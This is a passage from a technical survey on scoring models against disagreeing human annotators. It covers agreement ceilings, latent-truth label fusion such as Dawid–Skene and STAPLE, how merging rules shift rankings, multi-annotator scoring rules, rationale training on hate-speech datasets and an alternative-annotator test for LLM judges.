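Their alternative corrects a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. It then divides by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller and prevents extreme values. In a simulation with 500 items, this method reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 without correction to 0.048. An evaluator with only a few noisy annotations may have to report the raw score and say that the ceiling is unknown.

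### Keeping the ceiling separate from the score

Researchers often use the same annotations to calculate both the highest score a model can reach and the model's actual score. Chance agreement among a few annotators can then look like a real pattern that the model should predict.

Suppose people are evenly split over whether each text is angry or sad. No model can correctly predict a new annotator's label more than 50% of the time on average. If only three people label each text, at least two must agree, and the more popular label gets 75% of the votes on average. A researcher who treats these votes as the true split would therefore put the highest possible score at 75% instead of 50%.

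Correlations have a similar problem when researchers compare each annotator with an average that includes that annotator's own marks. Three people who mark at random would each correlate at about 0.58 with the average of all three. Tan and Deng therefore judge models against a lower estimate, which they get by comparing each annotator with the average of the others.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) avoids the circularity by splitting each text's annotators into two groups. It computes the ceiling from the first group's labels and the model's score from the second group's. In the angry-or-sad example, a predictor that copied the first group's majority would score only 50% against the second group, which would show that the 75% ceiling was false.

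Inoshita applied the method to GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with emotions by about 3.4 people each, to estimate what share of a classifier's errors no model could avoid because people themselves disagree. Estimates for the same classifier ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on how Inoshita corrected for the small number of annotators and for careless labels, so the classifier could have had plenty of room to improve or none. The only conclusion that held across all the estimates was that at least about a third of its errors were unavoidable.

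A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had scored above the ceiling. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning sign, not as superhuman performance. The ceiling may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the ceiling and the score may measure different things.

Splitting the annotators into two groups works less well when there are few of them. With three people per text, two set the ceiling and only one is left to score the model. Splitting also doesn't remove a bias that all the annotators share, since both groups have it.

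### Noise makes models harder to rank

If annotators' errors are independent, noise shrinks every model's expected correlation by the same factor. The better model still has the higher expected score, but the gap is smaller, so the worse model is more likely to score higher by chance in any one test. Adding annotators widens the gap, and adding items makes both scores more precise.

The table compares the two options for the models with true correlations of 0.60 and 0.70. Its figures come from a standard approximation for normally distributed scores, with an assumed correlation of 0.50 between the two models' outputs.

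| Items | Annotators per item | Expected scores | Chance that the better model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.35 and 0.41 | 74% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.47 and 0.55 | 83% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.35 and 0.41 | 87% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.55 and 0.64 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.35 and 0.41 | 98% |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.60 and 0.70 | 93% |

For the same number of annotations, adding items helps more than adding annotators in this example, even though it doesn't change the ceiling. With only 100 items, even perfect knowledge of the true values would leave a 7% chance of getting the order wrong. The balance may differ for other scores, and when items are scarce, as with scans of a rare disease, adding annotators may be the only option. At least some items need several annotators, because a test with one per item gives no information about reliability. The items must also be independent. Because people mark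 words in phrases, 300 words from one text are not 300 separate tests.

The street-safety study shows how large a difference can go unnoticed. Parkinson and colleagues tested a second system that had scored 44% higher than the first on a benchmark of 49 images. On the 494 local images, its correlation with the ratings was 0.250, compared with 0.262 for the first system, even though the two systems' predictions correlated with each other at only 0.155. The published test implies a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference, so the two correlations with the ratings would have had to differ by about 0.12 to be distinguishable. With a ceiling of 0.737, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.16 in true correlation.

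Some datasets may be too noisy to separate the best current methods. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) proposes testing this by simulating true labels and human-like predictions to find the highest scores a dataset can support. It concludes that methods had reached this limit on a commonly used dataset for detecting controversial topics, and that further progress required more data with the same level of agreement. A classifier that scores above a realistic simulated human may only have learned the dataset's noise, so a researcher would need new annotations to find out whether it is really better.

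## Estimating a hidden true annotation from several annotators

An evaluator who wants one score per model usually merges the annotations into a single reference annotation first. The simplest way is a majority vote, which gives a careful specialist and a careless worker the same weight. Statistical models of a latent truth are meant to improve on this. They assume that one correct annotation exists and estimate it together with each annotator's reliability.

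### One true label and a fixed pattern of errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from medical records, in which doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the correct one. Their model has three parts:

- z_i is the true label of item i, which nobody observes.
- π_k is the share of items whose true label is k.
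- θ_j(k, m) is the probability that annotator j gives the label m to an item whose true label is k.

A researcher who knew the true labels could find each annotator's error rates by counting. A researcher who knew the error rates could work out the probable true labels with Bayes' rule. Since both are unknown, an algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess at w_ik, the probability that item i has the true label k. The share of annotators who chose k will do.
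2. In the maximization step, treat these probabilities as fractional counts and compute the error rates and label shares from them:

θ_j(k, m) = Σ w_ik over the items that j labelled m / Σ w_ik over all the items that j labelled

π_k = average of w_ik over all items

3. In the expectation step, use those rates to update the probabilities. If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave item i, then

w_ik = π_k Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_l π_l Π_j θ_j(l, y_ij)

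4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round of the algorithm either raises the probability of the observed labels under the model or leaves it unchanged. But the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better only than nearby solutions, so a different first guess may lead to a different answer.

In Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, one example has two possible labels, and 20% of items truly have label 1. Two annotators choose label 1 and a third, more accurate one chooses label 2. Multiplying the share of each label by the annotators' probabilities gives

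label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

label 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of label 1 is therefore only 0.11, although it won the vote. An annotator who answers without looking at the items has no effect on this calculation. If someone chooses label 1 for 90% of items whatever their true label, both products shrink by the same factor, so the probability doesn't change.

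Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to infer the senses of words in sentences from the labels of up to 25 crowd workers per item. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained annotators. The model gave one sense a high probability for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that the error rate of the merged labels falls exponentially as annotators are added, if the model's assumptions hold. The model's probabilities depend on the same assumptions, so they are not independent evidence that the labels are right.

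MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, is a simpler model designed for crowd workers. It assumes that a worker either gives the true label or ignores the item and picks a label according to personal habit. With three labels, such as hateful, offensive and normal, MACE estimates three numbers per worker, while the Dawid–Skene model estimates six. Having fewer numbers to estimate helps when each worker has labelled only a few items. But MACE cannot describe a worker who reads every post carefully and still mistakes offensive posts for hateful ones.

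### STAPLE and the outvoted majority

*Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) applied the idea to outlines of structures in medical images, drawn by people or by programs. Each pixel is an item with two possible labels, inside the structure (foreground) or outside it (background). Each annotator j's reliability is described by sensitivity, s_j, the share of true foreground pixels that the annotator marks, and specificity, t_j, the share of true background pixels that the annotator leaves unmarked.

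The full method can also take into account where a structure usually lies and favour connected regions. In its basic form, it treats each pixel separately. If p is the prior probability that a pixel is foreground, the expectation step is

w_i = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

A is the product, over all annotators, of s_j for those who marked the pixel and 1 − s_j for those who did not. B is the product of 1 − t_j for those who marked it and t_j for those who did not. The maximization step is

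s_j = Σ w_i over the pixels that j marked / Σ w_i over all pixels

t_j = Σ (1 − w_i) over the pixels that j left unmarked / Σ (1 − w_i) over all pixels

Suppose an image has five pixels with foreground probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. An annotator who marked the first and third pixels gets a sensitivity of 1.2/2, or 0.60, and a specificity of 2.2/3, or 0.73.

One annotator's label can outweigh the opposite label from two others. Suppose a pixel has a prior probability of 0.1 of belonging to the true annotation. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.999 marks it, and two annotators, each with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95, do not. If the annotators make errors independently, the pixel probably belongs to the true annotation.

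foreground: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0150

background: 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0008

The probability that the pixel is foreground is 0.0150/0.0158, or about 0.95. The first annotator almost never marks a background pixel, so their mark multiplies the odds of foreground by 600. The other two miss half of all foreground pixels, so each blank only cuts the odds by about half.

The result depends heavily on the first annotator's estimated specificity:

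| Specificity of the first annotator | Probability that the pixel is foreground |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.27 |

A change of two percentage points is enough to remove the pixel from the reference annotation. Whether the pixel is included also depends on the cut-off. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* uses 0.95, the default in a common software package, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* uses 0.999. The example pixel has a probability of 0.949, so it would be included at a cut-off of 0.5 but excluded at either of these.

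### What the model assumes

The Dawid–Skene model and STAPLE assume that each item has one true label, that annotators make errors independently of one another given that label, and that each annotator's error rates stay the same across items.

The first assumption fails for ambiguous items, annotators with different viewpoints, and texts with two sufficient reasons, such as the review with the dull plot and terrible acting. Suppose most annotators call a post hateful only if it attacks a group, while a minority uses a broader definition. The model tends to treat the majority's definition as the truth and the minority's as a pattern of errors. A majority vote overrules the minority one item at a time, but the model also uses those disagreements to set the weight of the minority's labels on other items.

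Annotators' errors are not independent when they share a habit. Suppose an image has 10,000 background pixels and two annotators each wrongly mark 100 of them. If their errors were independent, they would overlap on about one pixel. But if both annotators draw generous outlines around the same finding, most of their 100 extra pixels will coincide. Independent errors would almost never overlap that much, so the model is likely to label those pixels as part of the finding. Shared training and difficult items can have the same effect. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names.

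An annotator can have stable error rates without being consistent. A pathologist who gives the same slide two different diagnoses at different times still fits the model, as long as the chance of an error is the same for all slides with that true diagnosis. That condition rarely holds when annotators outline a structure, because they disagree mostly at its edges.

He (2026), in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, tested an extreme case with six simulated annotators. Three were accurate on the left half of an image and poor on the right, and the other three were the reverse. The average Dice coefficient (equivalent to F1) against the known truth was 0.79 for majority voting and 0.50 for STAPLE, which gives each annotator one sensitivity and one specificity for the whole image. A variant with separate rates for different parts of the image scored 0.44. He attributes this to a safeguard in the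 variant that pulls the local rates towards the misleading whole-image rates.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared mistake

A model is identifiable if, with unlimited data, only one set of values for its unknowns fits. The basic model is not identifiable with two annotators. Suppose each marks 20 words of a 100-word text, and ten of those words are marked by both. If the first annotator is always right, the second found ten of the 20 true words and wrongly marked ten others. The roles could also be reversed. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and so do many in between.

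Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data can show whether there are too few frequencies to estimate all the unknowns. For labels with two options, the unknowns are the share of items whose true label is positive and two error rates per annotator. The data give the frequency of each combination of answers, but one of these frequencies follows from the others because they add up to 1.

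| Data | Frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1 | 3 |
| Two annotators | 3 | 5 |
| Three annotators | 7 | 7 |
| Two annotators, two groups of items | 6 | 6 |

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses the last two arrangements to test whether a classifier's stated probabilities are right when any label may be wrong. Two annotators are enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of positives and each annotator's error rates are the same in both. Three are enough without groups if each annotator's answers carry some information about the truth. The two-annotator case matters for existing datasets because HateBRXplain and the collection of human rights cases each had two annotators.

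Even with three annotators, the data also fit a second solution in which "evidence" and "not evidence" are swapped and every annotator is mostly wrong. Researchers rule it out by assuming that annotators do better than chance.

Mistakes that annotators share are harder to rule out. Suppose a set of texts has 1,000 words, of which 200 are real evidence of hate and 50 only look like it, such as insults unrelated to the target group. Three annotators each independently mark 90% of both kinds and 5% of the other 750 words.

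The model finds one class of 250 words and another of 750, and estimates the annotators' sensitivity at 0.90 and their specificity at 0.95. It gives a word that all three annotators marked a probability above 99.9% of being real evidence, but only 80% of such words are, and the annotators' real specificity is about 0.90. Adding annotators with the same weakness would raise the model's probability further, but the share of real evidence would stay at 80%.

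The annotations cannot reveal this error, because the annotators behave exactly as they would if all 250 words were real evidence. The model estimates whatever makes annotators respond alike and outputs that as the true annotation. A majority vote has the same weakness but does not attach a probability of 99.9% to the result.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem when they have no perfect test for comparison. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues) found that standard checks of a model's fit can be unreliable for detecting dependent errors between tests. Some newer models allow for dependence, but *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) notes that researchers cannot always tell whether it exists. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent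 Classifiers* (2015) adds a second hidden variable for groups of classifiers that err together. In general, the data do not determine that model's parameters either, partly because the added variable can take the place of the true label.

Distinguishing a mistake that annotators share from the truth requires information from outside the annotations. For a lung nodule on an X-ray, a later CT scan could provide it. For rationales, it is unclear what could, since good evidence is usually defined as what people accept as evidence.

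### STAPLE as a threshold on the average

STAPLE can also fail to use the differences between annotators that justify its complexity. Van Leemput and Sabuncu showed in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (2014) that in two common situations it does little more than count marks and apply a cut-off. One is when there are many annotators, because differences in their reliability average out. The other is when annotators all agree on large areas of the image, which makes them look about equally reliable.

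When the annotators have similar estimated rates, whether a pixel is counted as part of the structure depends only on how many of them marked it, and the cut-off can be far below half the annotators. Suppose a structure covers 100 pixels, each of five annotators marks 80 of them plus 100 background pixels, and two of the five mark a particular pixel. The table applies the STAPLE formula to the same marks in a cropped image and in a full one.

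| | Cropped image | Full image |
|---|---|---|
| Background pixels | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Specificity of each annotator | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Factor by which one mark multiplies the odds | 8 | 800 |
| Probability that the pixel is foreground | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The full image adds only background that nobody marked, yet the pixel's estimated label changes from outside the structure to inside it. The extra background gives every annotator a high estimated specificity, so each mark counts for more. The lower prior in the full image offsets this effect when one annotator marks the pixel, but not when two do.

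Van Leemput and Sabuncu tested their analysis on brain scans from 39 people, each with ten structures outlined by hand. For each of 20 scans, they used a program to warp the outlines from other people's brains onto it and treated the results as annotations. They then averaged these annotations and looked for the cut-off that came closest to STAPLE's result.

| Annotations | Closest cut-off | Dice between the two results |
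|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 37 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

With five annotations, STAPLE included a pixel if two of them did. With 37, five or six were typically enough, whereas a majority vote would require 19. As annotations were added, its result approached the union of them all.

Leaving out the pixels on which all annotations agreed brought the cut-off much closer to half, but the basic model could then hardly distinguish foreground from background. With 15 or 37 annotations, the most probable solution reversed the two in more than 20% of cases. STAPLE gave sensible results in those cases only because it got stuck at a less probable solution. Adding the assumption that annotators do better than chance solved the reversal problem.

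With only five annotations, STAPLE also often failed to find the best answer. Even with that extra assumption, other starting values led to a more probable set of error rates in 23% of cases. A direct search over possible outlines typically found ones more than 100,000 times as probable as STAPLE's. Few datasets of human annotations have more than five annotators per item, so the results with five annotations matter most for match scores. However, the warped outlines are only a rough substitute for human annotations, because one program produced them all and they may share its errors.

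### Small targets in synthetic images

He tested the same weaknesses on synthetic images, where the truth is known exactly. Each image showed a bright shape on a dark background. The simulated annotators shifted the shape's edge inwards or outwards and then switched individual pixels at random. The table gives the average Dice score with the true shape for five annotators.

| Share of the image that is foreground | Majority vote | STAPLE |
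|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 9% | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.05 |

He attributes the collapse to a feedback loop. With few foreground pixels, the sensitivity estimates become unstable and fall. This lowers the foreground probabilities, which lowers the sensitivity estimates further, until the whole image counts as background.

The scores suggest that STAPLE marked too much of the image rather than too little, since an empty mask would have a Dice of 0, not 0.28. If STAPLE's mask contained the whole shape, a Dice of 0.28 at 5% foreground would mean that it covered about 30% of the image. This is plausible if STAPLE accepted nearly every pixel that anyone had marked, because five annotators who each wrongly mark 5% of the background at random will together mark about 23% of it. That explanation also fits the low cut-offs that Van Leemput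 and Sabuncu found.

If so, the size of the collapse depends on how He simulated mistakes. People who outline a tumour err by drawing a connected region that is too large, too small or in the wrong place, not by scattering isolated marks over the rest of the image. Real annotations would therefore contain far fewer scattered errors for STAPLE to accept. He says the results need to be confirmed on three-dimensional clinical images with real annotators.

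Another of He's results needs similar caution. STAPLE started from 20 settings for each set of annotations, and 95% of them led to a solution worse than the best one found. With 20 starts, 95% is every start except the best. The starts differed in the assumed share of foreground. If the program held that share fixed, it was solving 20 slightly different problems rather than one problem with many local solutions. The choice of start still mattered with three or five annotators, since Dice differed by about 0.54 between the best and worst starts.

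Synthetic tests can show that a method fails even when a single truth exists. But the person who writes the simulation decides how often annotators share mistakes and whether each item has one correct annotation, so the results cannot establish either for real data.

### Proposed remedies

He recommends majority voting for up to ten annotators. For those who still use STAPLE, he advises leaving out pixels on which everyone agrees and avoiding targets that cover less than 10% of the image. He also advises trying at least ten starting points, keeping the most probable solution, and checking whether the estimated error rates are plausible.

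*Label Fusion Strategy Selection* also reports that leaving out the pixels annotators agree on significantly improves STAPLE's results. But when these pixels are left out, a more thorough search for the most probable solution can make the result worse. In the brain scans, that solution sometimes had foreground and background reversed. The evaluator also has to build in the assumption that annotators do better than chance.

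The 10% limit affects some kinds of annotation more than others. The highlights in HateXplain are well above it, whereas a lung nodule covers a tiny part of a scan. Cropping the image raises the share of foreground, but the choice of crop can then determine which pixels count as foreground, as the example with five annotators shows.

Some methods also use the image itself. *iSTAPLE* combines the annotations with pixel brightness. A neural network trained on both the images and the annotations reached a Dice of 0.999, compared with 0.836 for majority voting. This is weak evidence about performance on real images, because the shapes were so much brighter than the background that a simple brightness cut-off would have found almost every pixel in them. The network's training also used the true shapes, which an evaluator doesn't have.

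Lampert and colleagues think methods that use the image are the most promising, but warn that such methods can be circular. If a method uses brightness to estimate the true annotation, a model that relies on brightness will match that estimate better, whether or not brightness is good evidence.

Researchers in other fields instead use outside information about the annotators. In the Cooke method, which Lampert and colleagues mention, experts also answer questions from their field whose answers are already known, and those who do well get more weight. This avoids judging annotators by their agreement with one another, but it assumes that someone who does well on these questions also does well on the disputed ones.

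### What merging does to a match score

Lampert and colleagues measured how the choice of reference annotation affects comparisons between detectors. For each of four image tasks, they scored four detectors against each annotator's markings and against several merged references. The merged references included all pixels marked by any annotator, those marked by at least half of the annotators, those marked by at least three-quarters, and the output of STAPLE.

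| Task | Annotators | Different rankings of the four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines in photographs | 5 | 3 |
| Fissures in aerial images | 13 | 3 |
| Landslides in satellite images | 5 | 1 |
| Blood vessels in the retina | 2 | 3 |

One of the photograph rankings came from a scoring rule that tolerates small shifts, and the others came from the choice of reference. The ranking was stable only for landslides, where the annotators agreed most.

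For fissures, scoring the detectors against each of nine of the 13 annotators ranked them in the same order as the rule that required half of the annotators to agree. Scoring them against each of the other four gave the same ranking as STAPLE. The rule that required three-quarters to agree put a different detector first, which no individual annotator's marks did. For blood vessels, one detector came second or last depending on the reference. The best detector usually stayed first, but Lampert and colleagues attribute that partly to its large lead.

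Detectors also generally scored higher against the vote than against individual annotations. All 13 annotators agreed on only about 0.7% of the pixels that any of them had marked as fissures. Annotators agree most on dark cracks against a lighter background, and detectors respond to the same contrast. Voting therefore keeps the cracks that are easy to detect and drops the faint ones. Lampert and colleagues consider the resulting scores too optimistic. Part of the increase may be legitimate, because voting also removes individual annotators' mistakes, but it cannot distinguish a mistake from a faint crack that only a few people noticed.

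This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. For example, three annotators might all mark the same 100 obvious pixels, and each might also mark 30 faint ones that the others miss. Detector A finds only the obvious pixels, and detector B finds all 190 marked pixels.

| Reference annotation | F1 of detector A | F1 of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator separately | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.69 |
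| Everything that anyone marked | 0.69 | 1.00 |

B is the better detector if the faint pixels are real, but A is better if they are annotators' mistakes. Scoring against the majority vote gives A a perfect score without showing which is true. A classifier whose attention map shows only the most obvious words in a text would benefit in the same way.

Where annotators were fairly similar, scoring a detector against STAPLE's estimate gave roughly the average of its scores against the individual annotators. On outlines in photographs, where annotators differed most, STAPLE gave some of the lowest scores.

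Merging annotations can change the type of error a model appears to make even when it doesn't change how models rank. In *A Soft STAPLE Algorithm Combined with Anatomical Knowledge* (Kats, Goldberger and Greenspan, 2019), four versions of a neural network outlined damage from multiple sclerosis in brain scans of 15 patients, each with outlines from seven experts. All four networks had a Dice score about four points higher against the merged STAPLE mask than against the experts separately, and they ranked in the same order. But for the network trained on ordinary STAPLE masks, precision was 53% against the experts and 67% against the merged mask, while recall fell from 60% to 53%. The network therefore seemed to mark too much when compared with the experts and too little when compared with the merged mask, as one would expect if that mask was larger than a typical expert's outline.

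A model's match score against a merged reference therefore depends partly on the merging rule. An evaluator can test how much the rule matters by scoring the models against a strict reference, such as the pixels that at least three-quarters of annotators marked, and an inclusive one, such as the pixels that any annotator marked. If the two references rank the models differently, the annotations do not support a single ranking, and the evaluator has to report the scores for each reference or score the models against each annotator separately.

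## Scoring a model against several annotators without merging them

An evaluator can compare the model with each annotator separately, so that the result doesn't depend on a rule for merging their annotations. But evaluators usually have to report one number per model, so they still have to choose how to combine the separate scores, and that choice can also change which model scores highest.

### Four scoring rules

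Let M be the words that a model's attention map picks out, A_j the words that annotator j marked, k the number of annotators, and s a match score such as IoU.

- Majority: s(M, A_maj), where A_maj contains the words that more than half of the annotators marked. This rule merges the marks first, so it serves here as the point of comparison.
- Mean: the average of s(M, A_j) over all annotators.
- Best match: the highest s(M, A_j) for any annotator.
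- Soft annotation: each word i gets p_i, the share of annotators who marked it. If the map gives the word a weight m_i between 0 and 1, a graded version of IoU is

soft IoU = Σ min(m_i, p_i) / Σ max(m_i, p_i)

Suppose a text has eight words. Two annotators mark words 1 and 2, and a third marks words 7 and 8. The table gives the IoU of three possible models.

| Words the model marks | Majority | Mean | Best match | Soft annotation |
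|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1, 2, 7 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |

Under best match, the model that marks only words 7 and 8 does better than the model that marks all four, but it does worse under the other three rules.

The majority rule ignores the third annotator, whose marks could move to words 4 and 5 without changing any score in that column. The mean counts everyone but favours a model that matches the largest group. Best match gives full credit for matching any one annotator, which is right for the film review that mentions a dull plot and terrible acting, where either reason is enough, but wrong if the third annotator clicked on the last two words to finish quickly.

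Soft annotation favours a model that divides its weight as the annotators divided their marks. A map with weights of 0.67 each on words 1 and 2 and 0.33 each on words 7 and 8 would score 1. This suits a study of how widely people share a view of each word, but it penalises a model for relying on one of two sufficient reasons. The scores also depend on the formula. Under soft IoU, the model that marks all four words ties with the one that marks only words 1 and 2. If the evaluator instead scales the map and the soft annotation so that each adds up to 1, and then adds up the smaller of the two weights for each word, the first model scores 0.83 and the second scores 0.67.

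### Adding annotators

Researchers in grammar correction have the same problem, because a faulty sentence often has several good corrections. In *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction*, Klinger, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare ways to score a program against all of them. They point out that adding another correction can lower an average score but never a best-match score. The same is true of annotators' marks. If a fourth annotator marks words 3 and 4, the mean score of the model that marks words 1 and 2 drops from 0.67 to 0.50, while its best-match score stays at 1.

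Klinger and colleagues also describe a compromise, an average that weights each score s_j in proportion to exp(τ s_j). When τ is near 0, this is close to the ordinary mean, and as τ grows, it approaches best match. In the eight-word example, the model that marks words 7 and 8 overtakes the one that marks all four once τ exceeds 0.69. An evaluator can therefore change which model ranks higher by changing τ, so the value needs an independent justification.

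The best-match score can't fall as annotators are added, so a high score becomes easier to reach, even for a model that has learned nothing. This would happen, for example, if the model and every annotator each marked two of the eight words at random.

| Annotators | Expected mean IoU | Expected best-match IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

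Best-match scores from datasets with different numbers of annotators are not comparable, because a model has more chances to match someone when there are more annotators. One remedy is to hold out each annotator in turn, then find the best match for both that person and the model among the remaining annotators. Both then have the same number of chances to match.

### What happened when the form of the rationale changed

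The same choice arises in training, when researchers use human rationales to teach a classifier which words to attend to. Muscato and colleagues tested several forms of rationale on HateXplain and HateBRXplain, along with randomly sampled words. The hard form keeps the words a majority marked, the union keeps every word anyone marked, and the soft form gives each word a graded value that reflects all the annotators.

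They used two existing training methods. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) works in two stages: the model first learns to fill in hidden parts of the human rationale, then learns to classify posts. Supervised rational attention (SRA) does both at once, by minimising

total loss = label loss + α × rationale loss

The rationale loss measures how far the model's attention weights are from the human rationale, and α was 10. The table gives selected results. Where the team tried several loss functions for the soft form, the table shows only the results for the version trained with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

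| Dataset and method | Form of rationale | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, SRA | Hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| | Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| | Random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| | Soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| HateXplain, MRP | Hard | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| | Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| | Soft | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| HateBRXplain, SRA | Hard | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
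| | Union | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| | Random | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| | Soft | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer forms generally do better. The clearest support is in the label predictions. With SRA on HateXplain, the soft version's predicted probabilities diverged from the annotators' actual split by 0.120, compared with 0.180 for the hard version (0 is a perfect match). The soft version also had the highest token F1 and AUPRC on that dataset.

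On HateBRXplain, however, SRA with hard rationales led on all three scores. With MRP on HateXplain, the soft form was far ahead on IoU F1 and far behind on AUPRC, so the better form depends on the score. Training on randomly sampled words gave the highest IoU F1 on HateXplain. Its lead over the hard form is only 0.018, but if IoU F1 measured how well a model had learned the evidence, one would expect random words to do clearly worse.

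Hard rationales may have done well on HateBRXplain because words that two experts both marked are easier to learn. Each comment has two annotators, so a majority presumably means both. The experts also agreed with each other far more than HateXplain's workers did, so there was less disagreement to preserve.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the models with soft rationales usually had soft labels as well. The choice of loss function mattered about as much as the form of the rationale. For example, another soft version of SRA scored 0.105 on IoU F1 for HateBRXplain, compared with 0.429 in the table. The published formulas for IoU and token F1 also don't specify which form of the human rationale is the reference. If each model was scored against the form it was trained on, the rows are not directly comparable.

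Across about ten configurations on HateXplain, IoU F1 and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01. Ten configurations are too few for a precise estimate, but the two scores are not interchangeable.

Muscato and colleagues list several limits, including that they used BERT models, which are much older and smaller than current language models, and that they treated attention weights as the model's explanation, although these may not show what drove its decision. The team also trained with one fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

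*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that in hate speech detection, the union of annotators' marks, which includes words only some of them marked, helped the model more than the marks of a single annotator, who might mark too little. That study measured how useful the rationales were to the model, whereas the table shows how well attention matched them. The union's usefulness in training doesn't necessarily make it a good standard for scoring.

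### Models that predict each annotator's own rationale

A model that gives a single answer cannot match every annotator when they disagree. Some researchers therefore train models to give a separate answer for each annotator. Such a model could mark words 1 and 2 for the first two annotators and words 7 and 8 for the third, and score 1 against each of them. Disagreement would not limit its score as it does for a single attention map.

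Sarumi and colleagues built a version for written explanations, using the sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four people label and explain. Their classifier turns each pair into a list of numbers. It then attaches a second list that it has learned for the annotator and a third that encodes the annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. It uses the combined list to predict which labels that person would choose.

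A second model then writes the explanation. In one design, it receives a text prompt with the sentence pair, the classifier's probabilities and a description of the annotator. In the other, called a prefixed bridge, a small network converts the classifier's internal numbers into extra input for the second model.

| Model | F1 for labels | Word overlap with the annotator's explanation | Similarity in meaning |
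|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier without explanations | 70.5 | – | – |
| Text prompt | 92.3 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Prefixed bridge | 93.9 | 24.0 | 53.4 |

Sarumi and colleagues attribute the jump in F1 over the earlier result to modelling explanations, but some other difference in training or scoring probably explains it. Neither writer could have improved the classifier's predictions. With the text prompt, no training signal passes from the writer back to the classifier, and with the bridge, the team froze the classifier before training the writer.

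The explanation scores also don't show whether the models learned how individual annotators reason. They compare each generated explanation only with the one the same annotator wrote. If a model had captured an annotator's reasoning, its explanation for that annotator would have to be closer to the annotator's own than to those of the other three. One explanation from the text-prompt model ended with the classifier's three probabilities, evidently copied from its prompt. The test set had only 50 sentence pairs, and Sarumi and colleagues describe their findings for individual annotators as indicative trends.

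Even a successful model of this kind would be of limited use for checking a classifier's reasons. It predicts the evidence each person would cite, but the classifier makes one decision and may have used none of that evidence.

### Testing whether a model could replace an annotator

The four scoring rules don't include a passing score. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that a model is good enough if it represents the group of annotators about as well as a typical member does. Their test needs at least three annotators and works as follows.

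1. Set aside annotator j. For each item, compute how well the model's answer matches the remaining annotators on average, and how well annotator j's answer does.
2. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator j, and ρ_human the share on which annotator j does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. The model beats annotator j if ρ_model is significantly higher than ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
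4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

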